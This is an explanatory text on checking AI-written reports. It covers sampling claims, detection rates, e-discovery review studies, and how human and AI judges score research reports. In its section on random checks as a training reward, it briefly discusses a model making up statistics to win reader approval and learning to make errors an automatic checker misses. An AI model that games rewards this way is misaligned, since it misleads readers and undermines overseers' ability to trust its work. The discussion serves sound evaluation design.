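### Clustered errors and imperfect checkers

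Errors often come in groups, for example when an AI system misreads one study and cites it eight times. This doesn't affect the 57% figure if the evaluator picks individual claims at random. But she may prefer to check whole pages, because claims can lose their meaning out of context.

Suppose the report has ten claims on each of its 40 pages, and she checks every claim on four random pages. If the eight errors are on eight different pages, she has a 61% chance of finding at least one. If they are all on one page, her chance is only 10%. When she picks that page, she finds all eight and estimates that the report contains 80 errors. Checking 40 claims on four pages can therefore be much less informative than checking 40 claims picked at random from the whole report.

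The rule of three has the same weakness, since it assumes that the sampled items are independent. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, recommends that inspectors who suspect that faults share a cause count each item as good or bad, however many faults it has. Here the evaluator would count pages with errors instead of individual errors. If she finds a misread study, she should also check every other claim that cites it, but leave those extra checks out of her estimate.

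These calculations assume that the evaluator notices every error in the sample. If she notices 80% of them, her chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of 40 falls from 57% to 49%. If she notices 39%, as Shafto's proofreaders did with errors of meaning, it falls to 27%. The rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (sample size × detection rate), so if she finds no errors in a sample of 40, the upper limit on the error rate is about 9% at the higher detection rate and 19% at the lower one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

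False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the evaluator wrongly marks 1% of correct claims, she will find an "error" in 33% of flawless reports when she checks 40 claims. Someone should recheck each marked claim before rejecting a report because of it. If planted errors have shown how often she catches errors and raises false alarms, she can correct an estimated error rate for both:

true error rate = (share of claims marked − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

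Different checkers can get very different results from the same sample. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students independently checked an AI model's analysis of 198 random passages from financial reports. One judged 79% of the results completely correct and the other 92%. A larger sample would have made each figure more precise but would not have reduced the disagreement. Automatic checkers can also misjudge claims. When Masimov and colleagues reviewed claims that their AI checker had rejected, only 45% to 51% were real errors, depending on how the checker searched the guidelines.

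A small, careful sample can give a better estimate of an error rate than a hurried check of everything. An evaluator who rushes through all 400 claims and notices 39% of the errors finds about three, and her estimate will be too low on every report she checks. One who checks 40 claims carefully will often be wrong about a single report, but her overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out over many reports. But the hurried check is better for correcting the report, because it finds about three errors while the careful sample finds fewer than one on average.

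### Random checks as a training signal

Developers can also use random checks to reward a model during training. If evaluators score each report by the share of sampled claims that are correct, the reward is on average the same as if they had checked every claim. In 20 hours, they can check 40 claims in each of ten reports instead of all the claims in one, so the model learns from more varied work. Because evaluators might check any claim, the reward discourages errors throughout the report, not just in the parts they would usually look at when skimming.

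Manufacturers use a similar argument. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, sampling motivates suppliers to improve their processes because they have to take back rejected batches. Reducing a model's rewards during training can have a similar effect if the reductions are large and consistent enough. Harold Dodge, one of the method's pioneers, wrote in 1942 that inspectors should check more when a feature is important and less when earlier inspections have gone well.

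Rewards based on small samples are noisy, though. Suppose one report has four errors and another has eight, and evaluators check 40 random claims in each. The better report scores higher 43% of the time, the two tie 40% of the time, and the worse report scores higher 17% of the time. If the developer breaks ties at random, 37% of these comparisons will favor the worse report, which is more than the share of corrupted labels that halved the reward signal in Wu's experiments. The damage should be smaller here, because most mistakes involve reports of similar quality. But as models improve and serious differences become rarer, more comparisons will be this close.

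Large penalties can compensate for infrequent checks, up to a point. Suppose a made-up statistic makes a report more persuasive and earns it one extra point from readers. If evaluators check 10% of claims and notice 80% of the errors they check, they catch the statistic 8% of the time. Making up statistics then lowers the model's average reward only if the penalty is more than 12.5 points. Large, rare penalties also make the reward noisier, and a false alarm would punish an honest report just as heavily.

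Random checks may miss rare errors entirely. If a model makes a disastrous mistake in one report out of 1,000, it will make about ten in 10,000 training reports. If evaluators have the same 8% chance of catching each one, there is a 43% chance that they catch none, and the reward then never penalizes the mistake. Always checking the most important claims would help if evaluators can recognize them.

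Using an automatic checker to choose which claims people check would catch more errors at first, but the model might learn to make errors that the checker doesn't flag. Choosing some claims completely at random gives every claim a chance of being checked.

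## Manual and machine-assisted review of legal document collections

Long before AI systems wrote reports, lawyers had to choose between checking every document and checking a selection, and researchers have compared the two approaches. During discovery in a US lawsuit, called e-discovery when the files are electronic, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers have to find these among thousands or millions of documents and certify that they made a reasonable search. If they miss too many, a court can tell the jury to assume that the missing documents would have hurt their client.

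The traditional method is to read every document. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes one such review, carried out after the US Department of Justice requested documents about Verizon's purchase of the phone company MCI. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 documents.

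### What keyword searchers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword search on about 40,000 documents (350,000 pages) from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers on the case wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. For each request, the lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

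Blair and Maron then drew random samples from promising parts of the collection that the searches hadn't retrieved. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests that the researchers scored, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average. This is an upper limit, because the parts nobody sampled probably contained more relevant documents.

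Precision averaged 79%, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence. They could see that most of the documents they received were relevant, but they couldn't see the relevant documents the searches had missed. Many of those used words nobody had thought to search for. The lawyers searched for an "accident" that the people involved called an "unfortunate situation", and engineers discussed "trap correction" under several other names, including "wire warp".

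Salton (1986), a leading researcher on search, replied that these results were typical of working systems and rather good. He also thought that broader searches would have found more relevant documents, but also more irrelevant ones. When Blair and Maron gave the lawyers some of the same documents again, their verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, so their judgment of individual documents wasn't the problem.

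### Ranking documents from human labels

Technology-assisted review replaces guessed keywords with examples. A typical version has five steps:

1. Lawyers find some relevant documents, often with a keyword search, and label them along with some irrelevant ones.
2. A program learns which features separate the two groups. A simple program gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights in a document, and converts the total into an estimated probability that the document is relevant.
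3. The program scores all the unread documents and ranks them.
4. People read and label the documents at the top of the ranking.
5. When few relevant documents are turning up, the lawyers stop and check a sample of what remains.

Some versions train the program once and then rely on its scores. In continuous active learning, each new batch of labels from step 4 goes back into step 2, so the ranking changes as people read. Once a reviewer marks an email about "wire warp" as relevant, other emails with that phrase move up the list, even if nobody would have searched for it.

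### Reviewing the same documents again

Knowing how well human reviews match each other helps when comparing them with software. About two years after the Verizon review, Roitblat and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,000 of its documents. Two teams of five experienced reviewers judged them all again without seeing the original decisions. The original lawyers had marked 488 of these documents as relevant, while Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438.

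The two new teams agreed on 70% of the documents, but kappa was only 0.24. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked 580. Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study, then settled the 1,487 disagreements, which left 955 relevant documents.

This gives two possible answer keys, and the same work scores very differently against each:

| | Recall and precision, original lawyers as key | Recall and precision, settled verdicts as key |
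|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49% and 20% | 77% and 61% |
| Team B | 54% and 18% | 84% and 56% |
| Original lawyers | – | 23% and 44% |

The $13.6 million review found less than a quarter of the relevant documents when scored against the second key. But this key favours the new teams, because any judgment they agreed on counts as correct. They also marked more than twice as many documents as relevant than the original lawyers did, so they may have defined relevance more broadly.

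Two commercial systems also classified the larger collection. With the original lawyers' decisions as the answer key, they had recall of 46% and 53% and precision of 27% and 29%. Their recall was about the same as the human teams', and their precision was slightly better. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was no less accurate than people, but the evidence for a difference either way is weak. Changing the answer key changed the human teams' precision by about 40 percentage points, several times the gap between people and software.

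### The TREC comparison

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, went further and argued that assisted review could work better than having people read every document. They used data from the 2009 round of TREC, a US government programme that tests search methods. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote an imaginary lawsuit with seven requests for documents.

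Eleven teams took part, and Grossman and Cormack analysed two of them. The University of Waterloo used active learning for four requests. H5, a legal search company, handled one by writing many narrow queries and refining them on samples. Grossman and Cormack compared both teams with the reviewers who had judged samples of the documents for TREC. These reviewers were mainly law students for the first two requests in the table below and lawyers at document-review companies for the other three.

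F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In each pair, the first figure is for assisted review and the second for manual review:

| Request | Share of documents people read in assisted review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.7% | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% | 84.0% / 9.5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.5% | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% | 76.4% / 40.0% |
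| Financial forecasts | 0.5% | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% | 76.9% / 16.7% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 2.4% | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% | 80.1% / 30.2% |
| Football | 4.1% | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% | 82.8% / 83.7% |
| Average | 1.9% | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% | 80.0% / 36.0% |

The difference in average recall isn't statistically significant. Assisted review found far more of the relevant documents for two requests, but there was no reliable difference for the other three. Assisted review has a much clearer advantage in precision.

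That advantage comes partly from how rare relevant documents were. The figures for the first request imply about 2,500 of them in the whole collection. Reviewers who found 76% of these and wrongly marked 4.4% of everything else as relevant would end up with about 1,900 relevant documents and 36,000 irrelevant ones, a precision of 5%. If they read only the 6,145 documents that Waterloo's reviewers read, the same error rate would add fewer than 200 irrelevant ones. So a ranking can greatly improve precision even if the reviewers are no better at judging documents.

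People still judged every document that Waterloo submitted. They spent about three seconds on each document in the ranked stage, and the team's four requests took 118 hours in total. TREC's volunteers had reviewed 21.5 documents an hour the year before. At that rate, reading the Enron collection once would take almost 39,000 hours.

### How fair the comparison was

The manual reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used the results to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the rest of the collection. The sample contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection did. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the reviewers might have done even worse on the full collection.

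The answer key is harder to defend. It began as the manual reviewers' verdicts. The competing teams could then appeal any verdict to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision. Verdicts that nobody appealed stayed in the key. The same lawyer had advised the teams on what counted as relevant, though the reviewers had the lawyer's written guidelines.

In the previous year's round, senior lawyers upheld about 80% of appeals, and for one request the appeals raised the leading team's recall by 47%. Many of the overturned verdicts may have been clear mistakes. But if a senior lawyer tended to side with the team on borderline documents, each successful appeal would have favored the team over the reviewers.

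Grossman and Cormack reply that the process probably helped the manual reviewers. If no team appealed a reviewer's mistake, it stayed in the key as a correct answer, and they noticed a few such cases. They also point out that the reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how the senior lawyers treated borderline appeals.

Grossman and Cormack picked Waterloo and H5 because these teams seemed most likely to show that assisted review could beat manual review. They already knew that the two teams had the best results on the five requests, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. They made their significance test stricter to allow for choosing from 11 teams, and the differences in precision and F1 remained significant, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the results still come from two of the strongest teams.

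The manual reviewers were volunteers or worked for companies that had volunteered their services. Their recall ranged from 25% to 80%, and professional reviewers produced the two lowest figures. A better-supervised team might have done better, but nothing in the study suggests that using professional reviewers would be enough to improve recall.

The study therefore supports its title's claim that machine-assisted review can be better than manual review. Reading every document doesn't guarantee the most complete result, and a strong team using software can do at least as well while reading about 2% of them. The study doesn't show whether an average team with average software would beat a careful manual review.

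Later results suggest that human help doesn't always improve the selection of documents for review. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, examined a TREC test in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two methods with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. They found no evidence that chance or inconsistent labels explained this ranking.

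### Oversight and disagreement

A reviewer can reject a relevant document because she overlooked something or because she doesn't think it is relevant. To separate these causes, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that both the assisted team and the senior lawyer had accepted:

| Reason for the miss | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | An email asking for fantasy football dues, when the request covered fantasy football | 65% |
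| Different reading of the request | An automatic warning about a full mailbox, which the senior lawyer counted as relevant to document destruction | 31% |
| Genuinely debatable | A question about where to store original guarantees | 4% |

The 4% is probably an underestimate of real disagreement. Grossman and Cormack did the sorting themselves, and they started with documents that two other parties had already called relevant, which would have removed many doubtful ones. They also looked only at misses, and only for two requests. Even one of the misses they classed as a plain error is debatable, because the email writer's plan to be "shredding 'till 11am" could be a joke or a reference to snowboarding.

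*Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) explains that other researchers think relevance itself is vague. Clearer instructions should help if unclear ones are the main cause of disagreement. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) had two people judge TREC legal documents, some with a general description of the topic and others with detailed guidelines. The guidelines didn't significantly increase agreement, although a modest benefit would be easy to miss with only two people.

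Stronger evidence of disagreement comes from a real case in Ireland, a claim of about $1 billion against the former auditors of a failed insurance company. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (2024), observed experienced barristers working in pairs. The two barristers in each pair received the same briefing and had 10% of their documents in common. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97% across 12 reviews. In one category, one pair reached 89% and another only 56%.

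Many of these disagreements were large. Some pairs rated relevance on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant". In one category, the two barristers were at least two steps apart on 20% of the documents. Lawyers who knew the case well checked some of the shared documents, but they agreed with each barrister about as often as the barristers agreed with each other.

Reviewers' standards also drifted during the work. In one review, four barristers read batches of documents from the same ranking. At first, all four marked more than 80% of their documents as relevant. As the relevant documents ran out, the rate gradually fell to 3% for three of them. When the last of the three reached 3%, the fourth was still marking 87% as relevant, having developed a broader idea of relevance even though the correct definition was in the briefing notes.

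Harbison and colleagues report that reviewers seemed to lose track of the definition more often as a review went on. A reviewer whose standard has changed can read every word and still give the wrong verdict, so this problem differs from a lapse of attention. Having pairs of reviewers judge some of the same documents revealed the drift quickly but didn't stop it.

The order of the documents may also matter. One of the tools included low-ranked documents to find the boundary between relevant and irrelevant ones, which seemed to confuse the reviewers. The other tool, which Grossman and Cormack had developed, supplied mostly relevant documents, and reviewers seemed more willing to accept doubtful ones. These observations come from a live case, so other differences between the tools could have contributed.

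Disagreement among expert judges also limits how well any review can score. According to Grossman and Cormack, an earlier TREC study by Ellen Voorhees put the practical limit at about 65% recall with 65% precision, because the judges agreed with each other only that closely. Waterloo and H5 scored higher, perhaps because they could consult the senior lawyer who decided the appeals.

### Checking the discarded documents

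At the end of a review, lawyers often take a random sample from the documents they are about to discard. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion. Elusion can be low even when recall is poor.

Suppose a collection has a million documents. The lawyers find 10,000 relevant ones and discard the other 990,000. They check 1,000 of the discarded documents and find that ten are relevant, so elusion is 1%. If that rate holds for the whole pile, they have missed 9,900 relevant documents:

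recall = 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 9,900) = 50%

They correctly discarded 99% of the pile but found only half of what they were looking for. The same elusion rate can mean almost anything, depending on how many relevant documents they found:

| Relevant documents found | Documents discarded | Relevant documents missed, at 1% elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
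| 1,000 | 999,000 | 9,990 | 9% |

The sample also gives only a rough estimate. With ten relevant documents in 1,000, the true elusion rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so recall in the middle row could be from about 36% to 68%. Software companies often describe a sample of 385 documents as having a 5% margin of error, but Grossman and Cormack warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that the margin for recall is several times larger.

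A larger sample won't help if the people judging it are too strict. Reviewers who want to finish have a reason to call doubtful documents irrelevant, because every relevant one in the sample lowers their estimated recall. If they recognized only five of the ten relevant documents in the example, recall would appear to be 67%.

Harbison and colleagues found that the elusion test could be unreliable in practice. For six categories, they compared its recall estimates with those from a broader sample that also included documents the reviews had already found. When the original reviewers judged the discarded documents, the elusion test gave a higher estimate in five of the six categories. In one category, it gave 67% and the broader sample gave 43%.

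Using different reviewers didn't reliably fix the problem. For another category, the original reviewers' elusion test estimated recall at 89%, while a second pair's test of the same review estimated it at 15%. But for an ambiguous category, the two estimates were 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify calling almost any document in the sample irrelevant.

A better design mixes discarded and accepted documents and hides which are which. Blair and Maron used a similar precaution in 1985. The sample also has to cover every stage that removes documents. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, the ranking software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers accept 75% of the relevant documents the software found. Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%, but someone who tested only the software would report 80%.

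### Review by language models

Someone can write instructions about what counts as relevant and have a large language model classify each document, without first collecting thousands of labels. A case study by Keeling and colleagues for the law firm Redgrave seemed to show a large benefit. A generative AI tool called aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while human reviewers working with an older ranking tool had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

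*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because human reviewers could reject documents that the older tool had selected, but nobody filtered aiR's selections. Human filtering usually raises precision and lowers recall. For example, if a tool finds 88% of the relevant documents and reviewers accept 73% of those, recall falls to 64%. When the reanalysis applied the human filter to both tools or to neither, the difference in effectiveness essentially disappeared.

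Even in the original figures, aiR had a lower F1 than the older process (43% compared with 49%). The expert who supplied the answer key may have had an idea of relevance closer to that of the person who wrote aiR's instructions than to that of the human reviewers, which could partly explain aiR's higher recall. Language models might still save a great deal of labour by reaching the same result with fewer human labels, but this study isn't good evidence that they find more relevant documents.

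Models have done much better than people on a narrower task, checking legal invoices against billing rules. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared models with lawyers and billing specialists. The best models had F-scores of 81% on individual charges, while the best human group scored 43%. The researchers worked for Onit, a legal software company. The result may not apply to document review, because billing rules are usually more definite than a request for everything that relates to a dispute.

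### From a collection to a single report

The clearest lesson for judging one long document is that people can be confident in a search because they see only what it found. For example, the automatic checker imagined earlier flagged five of the eight errors in the 400-claim report. More than 99% of the claims it didn't flag are correct, which sounds reassuring, but the other three errors are among them.

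Evaluators' standards probably drift too. An evaluator deciding whether sources support claims could gradually become more lenient, just as the Irish barrister developed a broader idea of relevance. Having the evaluator judge a few earlier claims again, or having a second evaluator judge some of the same claims, could reveal the change.

Ranking is less likely to work as well for finding errors in a report. Active learning works well when relevant documents resemble each other and there are enough of them to learn from. Eight errors in a report may have nothing in common. Ranking would help more if they shared a recognizable cause, such as one misread study. Reading in order of rank also suits a report less well, because its claims depend on each other more than separate emails usually do.

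A recall of 75% can be acceptable in a lawsuit, where the standard is a reasonable search and many emails may repeat the same facts. The same recall is much less reassuring for someone approving a report, because a single missed error could change the decision.

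## Judging AI-written research reports and literature reviews

Someone judging a research report has a written request, as lawyers in a document review do, but no fixed collection of documents. The report can draw on anything published on the subject, so two good reports may use different sources. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research systems, gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers between 2020 and 2050. One estimates total spending under three scenarios and shows how much the result depends on assumptions about income. The other divides older people into groups, such as those who live alone and may need deliveries, and active retirees who may want to travel. Both answer the request, and which is better depends on whether the reader wants to forecast demand or start a business.

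A report can also fail even if all its facts are right. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes a market report on devices that break open cells for laboratory work. The report says that growth in the biomedical industry has increased demand for the devices, but never explains which kinds of laboratory work are growing or why they need more devices. A fact-checker could confirm that the industry is growing and still have no reason to believe that this growth increased demand. So an evaluator has to judge a report's coverage, reasoning and usefulness as well as its truth, without a reference answer for any of them.

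### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest method is to show people two reports on the same question and ask which is better. They can consider any strength or fault, including ones the researchers never thought of. But a preference alone doesn't show why someone chose a report, and two people may choose the same one for different reasons.

Evaluators can instead score qualities such as relevance, coverage and support from citations separately. This shows where a report is weak, but it takes longer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also scored the qualities. Someone also has to decide how much each quality counts.

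The third method uses a list of criteria for what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Evaluators mark whether the report meets each criterion. This resembles judging a summary by content units, except that the criteria describe an answer that may not exist yet. Each judgment is fairly easy, and anyone can trace a low score to the criteria that the report failed, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of the list.

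### Two very different agreement figures

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences between whole reports from 16 evaluators with at least a master's degree. Three evaluators judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two evaluators agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two evaluators would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.428.

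For each research question, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used about 300 criteria that an AI model wrote from the links between Wikipedia articles. One criterion for a question about the origins of roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games, was that the report identifies the 1980 game *Rogue* as the genre's forerunner and namesake. Ten evaluators with PhD-level training split 3,695 judgments, each about one report and one criterion. Two people made each judgment independently, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.841.

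These figures might suggest that criteria make evaluators about twice as reliable, but the two groups had very different tasks:

| | Lv and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which report is better overall? | Does the report state this fact? |
| Reports | Pairs chosen to be close in quality | 12 reports on different subjects |
| Possible answers | Either report, with no ties | Satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied |
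| Kappa | 0.428 | 0.841 |

Lv and colleagues deliberately gave evaluators a difficult choice. Human reviewers and an AI model first removed reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning, leaving the two best for each question. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, two experts agreed on 73% of pairs when the reports came from two systems of clearly different quality, but on only 55% of pairs across all six systems.

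Two people can also prefer different reports even when neither person has missed anything, as with the two reports on Japan. In Lv and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.50 for questions about law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. People have much less room to disagree about factual questions, such as whether a report mentions *Rogue*.

Hurried reading may have lowered agreement too. Evaluators were told to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side, but the suggested time was only 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At 225 words a minute, an evaluator can read two reports twice in 15 minutes only if each has fewer than about 850 words. Evaluators with longer reports must have skimmed or taken more time than suggested.

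Even if both groups had judged the same reports, higher agreement wouldn't show that their judgments were more accurate. Huang and colleagues told their evaluators to judge only what the report contained, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. A report could state every fact on the list, add a harmful recommendation, and still get full marks from every evaluator. Researchers could plant faults in reports and test whether evaluators find more of them with a list than without one.

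### The same reports with and without criteria

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same 200 pairs of reports throughout. Three trained evaluators chose the more logical report in each pair or declared a tie. Logical quality meant how well a reader can trace, understand and verify the argument, which doesn't include checking facts against outside sources. The evaluators worked with no criteria, with general definitions of eight qualities, such as internal consistency and sufficient evidence, or with criteria tailored to the two reports.

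The last column below is the chance agreement that the published figures imply:

| Guidance | Two evaluators agree | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General definitions | 79% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Tailored criteria | 82% | 0.71 | 37% |

Kappa nearly doubled, although raw agreement rose by only 12 percentage points. Much of the increase in kappa came from the fall in chance agreement. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement can't go below 33%, and it comes close to that only if people use all three about equally. So the criteria changed how often people gave each verdict as well as how often they agreed, but neither change shows that they found more faults.

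The tailored criteria could also have produced agreement by steering all three evaluators the same way. An AI model that had read both reports wrote a question about each quality, pointed to passages to inspect, and gave examples of good and bad work. If it pointed to the wrong passage, all three might have missed the same fault elsewhere. The general definitions don't have this problem, and most of the improvement came from them.

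Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.35 using general definitions and 0.42 using tailored criteria, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for evidence. One report on household wealth in China helps to explain the difference. It divided the population into nine classes and gave the size of each as a percentage or a number of households. Each figure looks plausible alone, but the figures for classes two to nine add up to about 106% of all households, even without the richest class. Only evaluators who add up the figures will notice the error, so they will disagree with those who don't.

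Zhao and colleagues paid about $28 per pair for these judgments. If each of the three evaluators received that amount, each verdict cost about $84, and the full human-labelled set of 1,572 pairs cost about $132,000. The researchers used people only for this test set and trained their automatic judge on verdicts from other AI models.

### Experts judging literature reviews in their own field

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* used AI-written answers to research questions, mostly in computer science. The answers drew on and cited published papers, so they were in effect literature reviews. Five freelancers, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, judged them and were paid an average of $31 an hour. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had done similar work before.

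The researchers varied how well the evaluators knew the subject. "Near-experts" picked questions close to their own field from an existing set. "Deep experts" wrote new questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. They then judged three reports on each question:

- For relevance, they flagged passages that didn't address the question.
- For coverage, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the report included everything they had expected.
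- For citations, they picked five to eight central claims per report and checked whether the cited sources supported them.

The experts checked citations against the evidence supplied with the report and didn't have to read the cited papers. This is much faster, but an excerpt can support a claim that the rest of the paper qualifies or contradicts. Five to eight claims are also a small part of a long review, and the experts didn't choose them at random.

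The experts relied on what they already knew to identify missing work, and nobody ran a separate literature search. Someone who has worked on a question for years will notice if a famous study is missing, but may not know about a recent paper or one from a neighbouring field. Checking each report against papers sampled from an independent search would be more reliable.

The study compared both kinds of expert with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences in 39 of 60 comparisons (65%) and the deep experts' preferences in 43 of 75 (57%). The researchers concluded that AI judges can stand in for a general researcher better than for a specialist. That is plausible, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups also judged different questions, and one of the AI systems had to be replaced between the two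 tests. Only one expert judged each question in these tests, so there is no figure for how often deep experts agree with each other.

A follow-up is better evidence that knowing the exact subject matters. The researchers returned to 151 cases where an expert and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They showed the expert the AI judge's reasoning, where there was any, and let her keep her verdict, switch, or call the difference subjective. Deep experts and near-experts both kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the AI judge's verdict significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

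The near-experts may have been correcting real mistakes, or they may have given in to a confident explanation. Nobody established who was right.

### Agreement with AI judges

Across the study's 600 comparisons of reports on randomly assigned questions, two experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. These similar rates don't mean that the judge is almost as good as another expert. In the clearest cases, where the two experts agreed, the judge matched their verdict only 62.4% of the time.

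Adding more AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. When the researchers tried other models, the models' overall scores correlated strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.92), but none agreed with the experts more than 57.1% of the time. Correlation and percent agreement aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the models had preferences in common that the experts didn't share.

Lv and colleagues trained an AI model to write criteria that predict which report people prefer. A second model scored the reports against those criteria, and the evaluators' choice scored higher 65.7% of the time. The researchers treat the 71.4% agreement between people as a practical upper limit. The true limit could be much higher, because the correct answer in their test was the majority vote of three people, which is steadier than one person's choice.

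Suppose every pair is equally hard. For two people to agree 71.4% of the time, each must choose the more popular report about 83% of the time:

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.71

A judge that always picked the more popular report would then match the majority vote about 92% of the time. At the other extreme, suppose everyone agrees on 43% of the pairs and votes on the rest are coin tosses. People would still agree 71% of the time, but no judge could match the majority vote more than 71% of the time. The reported 65.7% could therefore be close to the best possible score or well short of it.

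In this study, criteria helped AI judges only when the criteria suited the question. With a fixed list of general criteria, the judge picked the report people preferred in 49% of cases, no better than chance. Tailored criteria made less difference in the CompareDR study. Wu and colleagues' full method, which combined criteria with side-by-side comparison and some fact-checking, matched 69 of 80 human preferences. The same AI model matched 67 when it only compared the two whole reports, so the extra steps may not have helped.

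### What a list of criteria leaves out

The roguelike report shows that a list of criteria can miss a weakness. The report met ten of the 12 criteria that Huang and colleagues published as examples, but its 31 numbered references lead to only three different articles. The person who asked for it wanted a "well-researched history" and might reasonably object to such a narrow base. None of the 12 criteria covers the number or quality of sources, because each concerns only whether the report contains a particular fact.

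A list can also miss differences between reports that both meet its requirements. In the CompareDR study, Wu and colleagues improved 40 reports, and people confirmed that the new versions were better. An AI judge that scored each report separately against the criteria detected only 6 of the 40 improvements. The full method, which also compared the old and new versions side by side, detected 32. One likely reason is that a report with top marks on a criterion can't score any higher. Human evaluators might have noticed more of the improvements, but they couldn't have recorded some of them on the same scoring form.

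As with content units, how the results are combined matters. Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate each of 72 reports from 1 to 10. The share of criteria that a report met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. The correlation rose to 0.83 with a score that accounted for how the facts were related and rewarded both breadth and depth.

Defenders of criteria reply that experts can revise a bad list. In the CompareDR study, AI models proposed criteria and three people independently decided whether to keep, revise or remove each one. All three chose the same action 93% of the time. The final list had 1,099 criteria. Of these, 192 were new, and the rest came from earlier tests or directly from the questions. The reviewers also tried not to penalize reports for taking a different but valid approach. Zhao and colleagues' evaluators could send back criteria that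 were unclear or didn't fit the quality being judged.

Revising the criteria should remove many bad ones, but reviewers are less likely to notice missing ones. The 93% agreement covers only criteria already on the list. Revision also takes time, since reviewing all 44,102 criteria in DRBench Pro at one minute each would take 735 hours.

Experts don't necessarily write better lists, either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* had five experts rank three lists for each of 25 questions. One list came from people, one from an AI model working alone, and one from a model that had merged points from several AI-written reports. The merged list won 70% of its comparisons, the list from the model working alone 40%, and the human-written list 28%. The experts had just judged reports on the same questions, so the merged points may have seemed important partly because they were familiar. A merged list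 also can't include a study that every system missed.

Reading a report is often the best time to discover a missing criterion, but Wu and colleagues fixed their list before judging began. This kept the comparison fair because nobody could add a criterion to help a favourite system. A compromise is to have evaluators finish the fixed list and then answer an open question about anything important it missed. If several object to the roguelike report's three sources, the researchers can add a criterion about sources to the next version of the list. They can then judge all the earlier reports against it before comparing their scores with new ones.

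## Reviewing large code changes

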